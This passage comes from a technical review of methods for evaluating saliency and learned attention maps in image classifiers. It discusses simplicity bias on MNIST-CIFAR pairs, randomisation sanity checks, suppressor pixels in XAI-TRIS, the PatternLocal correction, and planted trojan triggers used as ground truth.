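*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) gives an intuitive reason for this bias. Examples that a network already classifies well produce very small gradients. The derivative of the usual classification loss with respect to the score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.5. Once the digit alone raises $p$ to 0.999, $1 - p$ is 500 times smaller. This factor scales the updates to every weight, including those that could learn to recognise trucks.

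### Remedies that failed

In their 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues tried larger models, regularisation, ensembles and adversarial training, but most of the evidence comes from artificial lists of numbers with one simple feature and many complex ones. Yunis nevertheless credits the paper with showing that all four fail on MNIST-CIFAR pairs.

On those lists, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple feature when 249 complex ones were available. Regularisation by penalising large weights or randomly deleting activations (dropout) made no difference, nor did changing the optimizer. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, helped when all features were equally simple, because each network then relied on different ones. When one feature was simple but noisy, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so an ensemble of ten was no more accurate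 than a single network. Starting from a network that already used complex features somewhat reduced the bias towards simple features.

Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it, as a remedy on the MNIST-CIFAR pairs. Accuracy on altered images rose from about zero to between 98% and 99%, but they conclude that the networks still ignored the vehicle. The supporting table, however, gives accuracies of about 50% with the CIFAR half randomised, which would mean that the networks depended on the vehicle. This contradicts the text and the earlier results, so the column probably shows accuracy with the digit randomised.

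The test also put the vehicle half at a disadvantage, because each pixel value could change by up to 0.3. If the values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change that large can erase much of the difference between a car and a truck but leaves a white stroke visible on black. Training a network to withstand such changes therefore favors reliance on the digit.

### What a blank half says about a map

Suppose a sensitivity map for one of these networks highlights the digit and leaves the truck blank. The map is right about model use, because replacing the truck doesn't change the network's answer, but wrong about data relevance, because the truck predicts the label perfectly. The designer's relevance mask marks both halves of the image, so scoring the map against it penalizes the map for the network's behaviour.

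| Network uses the half? | Map marks it? | What this implies about the map | What this implies about the network | Effect of scoring against the designer's mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It is right about model use | It has learned this evidence | Rightly rewarded |
| Yes | No | It misses evidence that affects the output | It has learned this evidence, though the map hides the fact | Rightly penalized |
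| No | Yes | It marks evidence in the data, or merely conspicuous content, that the network doesn't use | It ignores available evidence, and the map hides the fact | Wrongly rewarded |
| No | No | It is right about model use and wrong about data relevance | It ignores available evidence, and the map reveals the fact | Wrongly penalized |

Using the designer's mask therefore gives the wrong result in both cases where the network ignores that half of the image. High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, because an accurate network must use something inside the mask but need not use all of it.

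A network can even rely on the least informative feature in the data. In another of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of 49 complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy, so a faithful map would put all its weight there.

The direction of cause is less clear for a learned mask, since the network may ignore the vehicle because the mask hides it. The information penalty of Zhmoginov and colleagues would favour this outcome, because either half is enough to classify the image and a small black-and-white digit takes far fewer bits to pass on than a colour photograph. If their model showed only the digit, the objective would be working as intended, and the blank half would not be evidence that vehicles are irrelevant to the label.

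### Scoring the map against measured use

The remedy is to measure model use first and build the answer key from the result. For each test image, one replaces one half many times with halves from other images and averages the change in the network's score $s$:

$$U_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|s(x_S, x_T) - s(\bar{x}_S, x_T)\right|\,\right]$$

One then repeats this for the other half. In the example with the score $6d + 2c$, half of the replacements come from the opposite class, and these change the score by 12 for the digit or 4 for the vehicle. The average changes are 6 and 2, so the digit accounts for 75% of the measured use, although the vehicle would seem to have no effect judging by randomised accuracy alone. A map meant to divide up the score should put about a quarter of its mass on the vehicle.

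For a network that uses only the digit, the new key marks only the digit. Two example maps can show how much this matters. The first is constant on the digit's 20 by 20 box and zero elsewhere. The second is constant on both the box and the whole vehicle picture, the same 400 + 1,024 pixels that the designer's mask covers.

| Map | AUC, designer's mask | IoU, designer's mask | AUC, measured use | IoU, measured use |
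|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only (faithful) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digit and vehicle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

Changing the key that the maps are scored against reverses their ranking. Both maps have a 1.00 share of their mass inside the designer's mask, so that score doesn't penalize the faithful map, but it can't distinguish the two. When the key is the pixels the network was measured to use, the second map's share falls to 0.28.

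The replacement should come from a real image. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) uses both random shuffling and an alternative that replaces one half's features with their average over the dataset. An average contains no evidence for either class, so if a network can classify the image from either half, replacing one half at a time makes both look unused.

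Replacing a half with one from the opposite class avoids this. A 1 paired with a car can come from a car image with a swapped digit or from a truck image with a swapped vehicle. The two originals have different labels, so whichever label the network returns is wrong for one and correct for the other. With equally common classes and random pairing, the error rates for the two kinds of swap must add up to 100%, so at least one half will show an effect. But the swap rates measure only which half the network follows when the two conflict, and a network that guesses at random gets 50% on both.

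Replacing halves also gives no information about the pixels within each half. Replacing smaller blocks gives finer detail, but the pieces fit together less naturally, so the network may respond partly to the visible joins.

A map also needs to be tested on a network that uses both halves. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) offers a suitable dataset.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* describes a version in which the digit only narrows the label down to a group of CIFAR-10 classes, and the picture determines which class in the group is correct. Networks trained on this version first use the digit to choose the group and then tend to confuse similar classes within it. Here, a sensitivity map that is blank on the picture would wrongly suggest that the picture is irrelevant to the label and that the network doesn't use it.

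### Ten classes and larger learning rates

MNIST-CIFAR pairs remain in use. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls them the standard test for simplicity bias. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues extended the dataset to all ten classes of both collections in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). In their version the two halves are no longer equally predictive, because the CIFAR-10 picture always determines the label, while the digit does not match the label in 10% of the training images (25% for fully connected networks).

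Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and found that larger rates generally made networks rely more on the CIFAR-10 picture. They used test images where the digit is unrelated to the label, so a network that used only the digit would get 10% right. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, got between 26.2% and 47.5% right, depending on the learning rate. Even the best result is far below the 84.9% that Miao and Matveev's network reached on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so the digit probably still had a strong influence. The learning rate made almost no difference for the fully connected network.

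Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Large updates quickly increase the network's raw scores, so while the network still follows the digit, it becomes very confident and wrong on images whose digit conflicts with the label. In a two-class example where the digit's class leads by a margin $m$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ for an image whose digit agrees with the label and $m + \ln(1 + e^{-m})$ for a conflicting one. If 10% of images conflict, they account for 65% of the total loss at $m = 2$ and 99% at $m = 5$. Training then concentrates on these images, whose labels can be predicted only from the picture. The original pairs contain no conflicting images, so this mechanism can't operate there.

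Barsbey and colleagues computed integrated gradients for networks trained with low and high learning rates, and their MNIST-CIFAR examples show more emphasis on the CIFAR picture at high rates. That agrees with the accuracies, but they present these maps only as pictures and don't score them against the effect of replacing one half of the image. For pairs of MNIST digits, one bright and one dim, they also computed the share of the map on the digit that determines the label. This share followed the same pattern across learning rates as a measure of how selectively the network's units respond to each class. This is useful supporting evidence, although a unit can respond selectively to a class without affecting the output. All these maps were computed after training, so the study doesn't test learned maps.

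### Forcing a network to use the vehicle

Yunis returned to the original two-class pairs and obtained networks that use the vehicle half. The method trains a small network with four fully connected layers, then finds the input directions that each weight matrix amplifies most, called its top singular vectors. It stores these directions (typically three per matrix) as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{V}$, restarts training from new random weights, and removes the stored directions from every update:

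$$\nabla W' = \nabla W\left(I - \tilde{V}\tilde{V}^T\right)$$

It applies the same projection to the weights. Each round adds more directions to the list, so the network gradually loses access to the patterns that identify the digits.

In early rounds, swapping the digit for one of the other class caused errors on nearly 100% of images, and swapping the vehicle had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 70% of images according to the text, or at least 60% according to a figure caption. The two error rates must add up to 100%, so the digit-swap error should have fallen below 30% or to at most 40%, respectively. Yunis reports that it fell below chance. Relying on the vehicle also raised the error rate on ordinary test images, because a small network recognises vehicles much less reliably than digits. Muon, a recent optimizer that gives more weight to less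 prominent directions, did not lead the network to use the vehicle. On larger image classifiers, Yunis's method produced networks that were no more varied than those from ordinary training with different random starts.

Yunis shows the first layer's top singular vectors as pictures. In the first round, two of them look like digit detectors and have little signal on the vehicle half, but that half becomes more prominent in later rounds. The pictures show weights, which are the same for every input, so they aren't sensitivity maps for individual images. Later layers could also discard what the first layer passes on. The networks from successive rounds would still be very well suited to testing sensitivity maps, because the input images and architecture stay the same while the networks' measured reliance shifts from the digit to the vehicle, and a faithful map should show that shift.

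Yunis also trained a simple classifier to tell cars from trucks using middle-layer activations. Its accuracy was 65.1% on networks from early rounds and 69.3% on those from late rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. Yunis cautions that the absolute figures are probably high because this classifier is nearly as powerful as the original network. The results still suggest that some information about the vehicle reaches the middle layers even when swapping the vehicle doesn't change the answer. A map that measures how much information passes through a middle layer, such as the noise levels of Achille and Soatto, could therefore mark the vehicle half of the image even if the network's output depends only on the digit.

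## Gradient maps and untrained networks as comparisons

A learned map's score is evidence of learning only if it clearly exceeds the score of the same model with random weights. A gradient map from an ordinary classifier is a tougher comparison because it also reflects training. If the gradient map matches the learned map's score, training a separate map has added nothing to what ordinary training provides.

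### An untrained module that already found the face

*A Novel Global Spatial Attention Mechanism in Convolutional Neural Network* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned map that acts directly on pixels and is the same for every image. The map is meant for medical images that all show the same organ from the same angle. For each pixel position, a small "pixel network" receives the brightness of that pixel and its eight neighbours in every image of the dataset. It returns a weight between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies each image by these weights before classifying it. The pixel network and the classifier train together, with a penalty on large weights.

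Xu and colleagues also tried the method on JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of ten women posing facial expressions, where they would expect high weights on the face. The map already resembled the face region when the pixel network had random weights, which they call "very surprising", and training increased the resemblance. They judged both maps by eye.

The result is less surprising given what the pixel network receives. The faces are in roughly the same place in every photograph, so background pixels have similar brightness values across the dataset, and face pixels have different ones. Any function of those values, even a random one, will tend to separate the two groups. The same would happen on MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every training image, so the pixel network would return the same weight for all of them and other weights near the centre. The random start would determine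 whether the weights at the centre were high or low, so this comparison needs many starts, but Xu and colleagues show only one.

They also stretched each map to the range 0 to 1 before plotting it. If the face covers half the image, an untrained map with weights of 0.51 on the face and 0.49 elsewhere would then look exactly like a trained one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Both maps have an AUC of 1, but the untrained map has 51% of its mass on the face and the trained one has 90%. The accuracy gain is also inconclusive. On JAFFE, the map raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 78.9% to 82.6%, but the test set has only about 43 photographs, so each one changes accuracy by 2.3 points. A simple penalty on individual pixel weights reached 82.0%.

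Random networks can also find objects in less uniform images. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) reports that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, localises objects surprisingly well with random weights, and that the results vary little between random starts. This holds for a method that locates objects from the network's middle layers. A method that also needs the final layer's trained weights did much worse. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, localised objects much worse with random weights than with trained ones. The effect therefore seems to come from the convolutional architecture, which many mask networks share.

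### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this comparison into two tests for maps computed after training. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either progressively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps for the same image before and after. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels to more than 95% training accuracy. Such a network has to memorise its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. A map that barely changes under either test can't show what the original network learned.

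Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and small networks for MNIST and for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Gradient maps changed clearly both with random weights and with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, gave almost the same maps when the weights were random. Its maps changed with shuffled labels but still highlighted most of the digit. They count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. But on one of their four similarity measures, its maps stayed as similar as those of guided backpropagation, which fits the earlier remark by Tjoa and Guan that trained and randomised networks can give similar Grad-CAM maps.

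With integrated gradients, the outline of the object was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps stayed high. However, the correlation between the signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

This happens because integrated gradients multiply a derivative by the image. On MNIST, the background is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network has learned. For example, suppose a digit covers 150 of the 784 pixels, with strokes of uniform brightness, and we multiply it by two unrelated arrays of random numbers. The absolute values of the two products have a rank correlation of 0.985, because 634 pixels are tied at zero in both. The signed values have a correlation of about zero. Both products also have 100% of their mass on the digit, which is a perfect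 score, even though they contain no information about any network. The same would happen to a learned map multiplied by the image before scoring.

Plain gradient maps can pick up structure from the image in another way. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Its derivative with respect to pixel $(i,j)$ is

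$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at locations where the filter's response is not negative and 0 elsewhere. In a flat region, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the derivative is constant. Near an edge, some are 1 and others are 0, and the derivative differs from its surroundings. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

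Later evidence also indicates that image structure can dominate these maps. In the 2026 watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues extracted the single pattern that best accounts for each method's maps of all test images. For all five methods, this pattern closely resembled the one extracted from an edge filter's output, and even the one from the raw images.

The weight test also works for maps that a model uses in its own computation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer with a built-in map over image patches. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was low, though the ordinary correlation was higher. A low correlation shows that the map depends on the weights, but a map that marked the wrong patches could depend on them just as strongly. The result is therefore not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the highlighted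 regions are what the model sees.

### When the task makes every map look right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail the weight test because of the task rather than a flaw in the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may highlight it too. The method then fails because the two maps agree.

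In their causal account, the task affects both the trained network and the choice of test image, so it confounds the comparison between networks. They therefore compare the maps over several tasks that the same image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\right] P(t\,|\,x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used only the natural task for each dataset.

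Yona and Greenfeld built new tasks from MNIST. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each digit with probability 0.5 and trained a network to tell whether the image was complete. For complete digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit and trained two networks on the same images, one to identify the addition and the other to read the digit. Both reached 99% test accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient map highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and none of these maps looked like those for a random network.

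Another test used the same idea with pairs of small photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was the class of the photograph from the first group, which appeared in a random position. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps were positive only on the photograph that decided the label. Maps from a random network were positive on both photographs, as were maps from a network trained on ordinary photographs but not on the pairs.

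These examples disprove the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the network. But the original finding still holds for an ordinary MNIST classifier, where the method produces nearly the same map whatever the weights are. The evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that because both methods pass the revised test, passing it may be too weak a condition to tell good methods from bad ones.

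For a learned map, the objection is mainly a reason to choose the images carefully. If an untrained mask network already covers the digit on plain MNIST, the trained network cannot do better. If every image also contains a distractor of the same size, an untrained network has no information about which object matters.

### A pixel with full sensitivity and no signal

Although gradient maps pass the randomisation tests, they are a poor answer key for a learned map when pixels share noise. The simplest case has two pixels. Let $s$ be a signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, let $d$ be noise that is independent of it, and let the label be $s$. The pixels are

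$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

A linear classifier computes

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)\,d$$

The noise cancels only if $w_2 = -w_1$, so the best weights are 1 and −1, or any positive multiple of them. With weights 1 and −1, the score is exactly $s$. The gradient map has the value 1 at both pixels, even though pixel 2 contains only noise and has no association with the label. This makes pixel 2 a suppressor pixel.

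If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a classifier can reach 84% accuracy from pixel 1 alone, 50% from pixel 2 alone, and 100% from both. A learned mask that hides pixel 2 therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%. Unless the penalty on visible pixels outweighs that drop, training will leave both pixels visible, and the learned map will mark the noise pixel just as the gradient map does.

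Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, count any importance that a map gives to a suppressor as a false positive, because they consider a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the label or the designer built one in. Their reason is that people often expect a map to find features that are truly related to the label. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, share this view and give a medical example. A model might predict epilepsy from seizure activity in one part of the brain and use a recording from an unaffected part to remove noise. A map that highlights both parts could lead a doctor to suspect the healthy one.

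On the other reading, the map describes the function correctly. Adebayo and colleagues do not discuss suppressors, but they describe a linear function's weights as the function's sensitivity to each input, and by that standard 1 and −1 are correct. Chen and colleagues would call such a map true to the model.

The second reading is hard to dispute as a statement about which pixels the model uses, since changing pixel 2 changes the score as much as changing pixel 1. The first reading is about which pixels are relevant in the data, and it relies on looking at pixels one at a time. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ determines the label, so the two pixels together carry information that neither has alone.

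### Tetrominoes on smooth noise

XAI-TRIS is a set of image tasks designed to include suppressors. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the planted features are tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. The background is independent noise at every pixel, heavily smoothed noise, or a photograph. Smoothing makes the noise on a shape similar to the noise just outside it. The pixels just outside the shape then act as suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it.

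In the simplest task, images of one class have a T near the top left, and images of the other have an L near the bottom right. The answer key marks both places in every image, because an empty top left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right. In another task, the shapes appear at random positions and rotations. In a third, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they are both brighter or both darker, or one of each.

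Clark and colleagues set the weight of the signal, from 0 (noise only) to 1 (signal only), so that the networks averaged at least 80% accuracy:

| Task and network | Signal weight, independent noise | Accuracy | Signal weight, smooth noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shapes, linear | 0.03 | 89.7% | 0.02 | 100.0% |
| Fixed shapes, convolutional | 0.03 | 90.1% | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| Moving shapes, fully connected | 0.575 | 88.9% | 0.375 | 99.5% |
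| Moving shapes, convolutional | 0.575 | 100.0% | 0.375 | 100.0% |
| Matching signs, convolutional | 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

With fixed shapes, the networks did better on smooth noise even though the signal was weaker, as one would expect if they use neighbouring pixels to cancel the noise.

The task with matching signs shows a problem with the definition of a false positive. Each shape is bright in half the images of each class, so no single pixel of a T or an L is associated with the label. If that association were the only criterion, the planted pixels would be as irrelevant as the suppressors. They count as important only because the definition also includes associations that the designer built in, and nobody can apply that part of the definition to a real photograph.

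Clark and colleagues compared 16 methods with four maps that ignore the network: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers and the image itself. Smooth noise lowered the scores in most cases, most clearly for moving shapes when the score was the share of a map's mass inside the shape. The Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods for both moving shapes and matching signs on smooth noise, presumably because a tetromino is the only thing with sharp edges on such a background. On another score, the fraction of the highest-valued pixels that lie inside the shape, most methods beat the four simple maps in most settings.

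Clark and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to suppressors. But if a network subtracts background noise, a map that correctly shows which pixels the network uses should put some of its mass on the background. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the drop comes from this and how much comes from errors in the map.

### Correcting a map for shared noise

For linear models, a correction has existed since 2014. Instead of the weight of each pixel, it reports the covariance between that pixel and the model's output, which is $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. In the two-pixel example, with both variances equal to 1,

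$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the noise pixel gets zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to neural networks with a method called PatternLocal. It begins with a linear approximation $w$ of the network around one image, from LIME or a similar method. It then computes the covariance of each pixel with the approximation's output $\tilde y$ over the training images, giving more weight to images close to the one in question:

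$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate. They use the approximation's output instead of the true label because the map should still describe the model.

In their three-pixel example, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ solves the task, and its derivatives are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. For an image with $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the derivatives are −1, 2 and 3, so $x_3$ has the highest sensitivity even though it contains only noise. The correction gives values proportional to −1, 2 and 0.

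Gjølbye and colleagues state that this works for any weighting that depends only on distance, but their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the pixels vary almost independently, so the method returns nearly the original weights. The zero is therefore exact only when the neighbourhood is wide.

On XAI-TRIS, they tested 11 methods on fully connected networks with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal did best overall on matching signs and on moving shapes. For moving shapes on smooth noise, it clearly beat the other methods that use the network but did no better than the two edge filters. They also gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise in 8 by 8 images with matching signs. All the other methods got worse while PatternLocal remained stable, which is good evidence that it removes the effect of suppressors.

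However, they chose each method's settings by how closely its maps matched the answer key on validation images. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings and LIME one, while the plain gradient map had none, so PatternLocal had more to gain from this tuning.

They give exact figures for a second dataset, brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows the earth mover's distance (lower is better) and the share of mass inside the lesions, first for all values and then only for values above 0.9:

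| Map | Distance, all values | Share in lesions | Distance, high values only | Share in lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1% | 0.102 | 17.3% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9% | 0.196 | 2.4% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4% | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% | 0.166 | 46.2% |

With all values included, PatternLocal scores worse than integrated gradients and even the edge filter on both measures. With only the highest values, PatternLocal has the lowest distance, but integrated gradients still have a far larger share of their mass on the lesions. Their results vary widely between images, however. Since the share of mass measures false positives most directly, PatternLocal's advantage on XAI-TRIS does not fully carry over to the lesion images.

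PatternLocal also assumes that a given pixel position has a similar meaning across training images. This is reasonable for centred MNIST digits but not for CIFAR-10 pictures, where the same pixel may show a wing in one image and sky in another.

### Controls for a learned map

The images with a digit and an added shape are a good basis for testing a learned map, provided that every image contains a shape, such as a rectangle or an empty circle. One model learns to name the shape and another to read the digit, and the following controls use the same images and the same score:

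| Control | What it means if the control scores as well as the learned map |
|---|---|
| Edge filter, and the image itself | The score requires no network |
| Mask network with random weights, over many starts | The architecture or the layout of the images explains the score |
| Mask network kept at random weights while the classifier trains | If accuracy is equal too, the classifier doesn't need the learned map |
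| Whole model trained on shuffled labels | The feature attracts the mask by its appearance, not by its link to the label |
| Gradient map of an ordinary classifier trained for the same task | The map component adds nothing to ordinary training |

A model trained on shuffled labels that it cannot predict may close the mask, which avoids the penalty, or open it everywhere and memorise the images. Neither outcome gives a fair comparison. The self-adjusting penalty of Zhmoginov and colleagues could keep the mask partly open. If the mask still opened on the rectangles, the likely reason would be their flat appearance.

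Testing for suppressors requires a separate comparison between independent and smooth background noise. If the mask opens on pixels around the shape only when the noise is smooth, one can replace those pixels with noise from another image. A drop in accuracy would show that the model uses them, so marking them correctly describes what the model uses, even though they lie outside the relevance mask.

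The most demanding comparison is between the two tasks. An edge filter, the image itself and an untrained network each give the same map for an image whether the label is the shape or the digit, so the share of mass on the shape is the same under both tasks. A learned map has to shift its mass from one object to the other across repeated training runs, since a single pair of networks could differ by chance.

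## From synthetic images to photographs

A map can pass all these controls on digits and shapes and still fail on an ordinary photograph. A pasted square has a sharp edge that a network can detect whether or not the square affects the label, whereas a dog's fur blends into the grass. The designer of an assembled image chooses the background at random, but in photographs ships tend to be on water and planes in the sky. Most assembled images also have only one region that determines the label. In a photograph, the evidence is spread over many parts of the object and the scene around it, so there is no clear line between relevant and irrelevant pixels.

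Success on synthetic images doesn't always carry over to photographs. The training method that Zhmoginov and colleagues used to find planted rectangles produced striped masks on some photographs of house numbers. The other evidence comes from images that reintroduce the complications of photographs a few at a time. Much of it concerns maps computed after training, so it applies to learned maps only indirectly.

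### Shapes on crowded pictures

The *Where's Waldo?* images in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* have cluttered backgrounds that are still independent of the label. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, with random colours, sizes, angles and positions. Four standard networks reached about 99% accuracy on scenes outside the training set. Comparing a map with the shape tests whether the map marks the pixels that determine the label. Because the networks are so accurate, the comparison also tests whether the map matches what the network uses, though only for the shape as a whole.

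The researchers used this answer key to choose among scores that don't need one, because they consider ground truth ill-defined for real photographs. The correct map depends on what the network has learned, which nobody knows in advance. If every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, the network will learn to use the cross. A map that marks the cross is then correct, though a user would judge it bad. This is a good argument against using one key for all networks, but it doesn't rule out a key measured separately for each network.

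Average Drop, a popular score, measures how far the class probability falls when the image is multiplied by the map. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a useless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real maps. The researchers propose replacing Average Drop with ARCC, the harmonic mean of three numbers: the ROAD score, the share of the image left unmarked, and the similarity between the map and a second map computed after masking the image with the first. They applied ten methods to the shapes and checked how closely each score followed the cosine similarity between map and shape (1 if the two arrays are proportional, 0 if they don't overlap). ARCC followed it most closely and Average Drop least.

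But ARCC may have done well partly because the decisive region in these images is often small. Suppose a map has the value 1 on exactly the relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ARCC's other two components are both 0.9. If the relevant pixels cover 2% of the image, ARCC is 0.93. If they cover 40%, as a large animal might, ARCC is 0.77. If the network uses both the animal and its surroundings, and together they cover 80% of the image, ARCC is 0.42. The map is equally accurate in all three cases, so a score that works on small shapes can be low for a correct map of a photograph.

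The results on photographs also varied with the network. DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference image, had the highest ARCC score of the ten methods on VGG11 (0.54) and the lowest on the transformer Swin-Tiny (0.07). The researchers acknowledge that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes and suggest adding more kinds of objects and objects that are partly hidden.

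### Triggers planted in photographs

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted features in real photographs. They pasted a 64-by-64-pixel patch, such as a smiley emoji, at a random place in one of every 3,000 training images and changed the label to an unrelated class, such as "bullfrog". Adding the emoji to new photographs then caused the network to classify them as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Such a hidden rule is called a trojan, and the patch is its trigger.

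Because adding the patch changes the answer, this design directly tests whether a map matches what the network uses. Casper and colleagues also blurred the edges of the patches so that the network wouldn't learn to associate sharp edges with the trigger.

They scored 16 methods and an edge detector on 100 photographs by how well each map correlated with the patch's known location. Only occlusion, which covers one area at a time and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. Five of the six better methods alter parts of the image and measure the effect. Grid saliency, the only method that located the planted texture behind the MNIST digits, also works this way.

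The edge detector is a weak baseline here because it responds to edges all over a photograph, so these are poor results for methods that have access to the network. However, the network may need only part of the emoji to recognise it, and the score penalises a map that marks only that part. A map that marks exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else has a correlation of only 0.48 with the whole patch.

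An earlier version of the comparison scored each map by its average absolute difference from the mask, and nearly all the methods usually did worse than a blank map. That result depends heavily on the choice of score. The patch covers 8.2% of the image, so a blank map has an average difference of 0.082. A map with the value 0.8 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else has a worse average difference, 0.108, even though it separates the patch from the background perfectly and has a correlation of 1 with the mask. A map that is blank except for one bright pixel inside the patch would score better than a fully blank one.

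Two of the other triggers would allow harder tests. One is a green star that changes the answer to "orangutan" only on photographs of wallets. To teach this condition, Casper and colleagues added, for each relabelled wallet, a photograph from another class with the star and its correct label. Comparing a map's mean value over the star in photographs of wallets and of other objects would test whether the map changes with context.

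For another trigger, they relabelled photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada", without pasting anything in. This is the most realistic design, but the trigger worked on only 30.8% of new photographs with forks, so the maps could be checked against the fork only in those. They compared the maps using only the pasted patches.

### Photographs with outlined objects

In trojan experiments, the background is independent of the trigger, but the natural backgrounds in the RIVAL10 dataset may help predict the label. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) presents the dataset, which contains 26,484 ImageNet photographs sorted into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with "equine" in place of "horse". Hired workers marked 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings and floppy ears. Each photograph has an outline of the object and of every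 attribute present.

The outline shows where the object is, but not whether a network uses it. To measure use, Moayeri and colleagues added random noise to either the object or the background and recorded the accuracy in each case, $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$. Their relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator adjusts for how well a network copes with noise in general. Suppose one network has 60% accuracy with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, and another has 85% and 95%. The gap is larger for the first network, but its RFS is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the second, which had less room for a gap. A negative value means that noise on the background does more damage.

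Adversarially trained ResNets had a much lower RFS than ordinary ones. In transformers, RFS rose with the noise level, so a network's relative sensitivity to the object isn't fixed. For images of ships, networks were often more sensitive to noise on the background than on the ship.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM maps with the outlines, which tests whether a map matches objects that people recognise. The average overlap was similar across networks even though their RFS differed greatly. The supplement to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* repeats the comparison with four other measures of overlap and finds no consistent separation between networks. A close match with the object is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the object more than on its surroundings.

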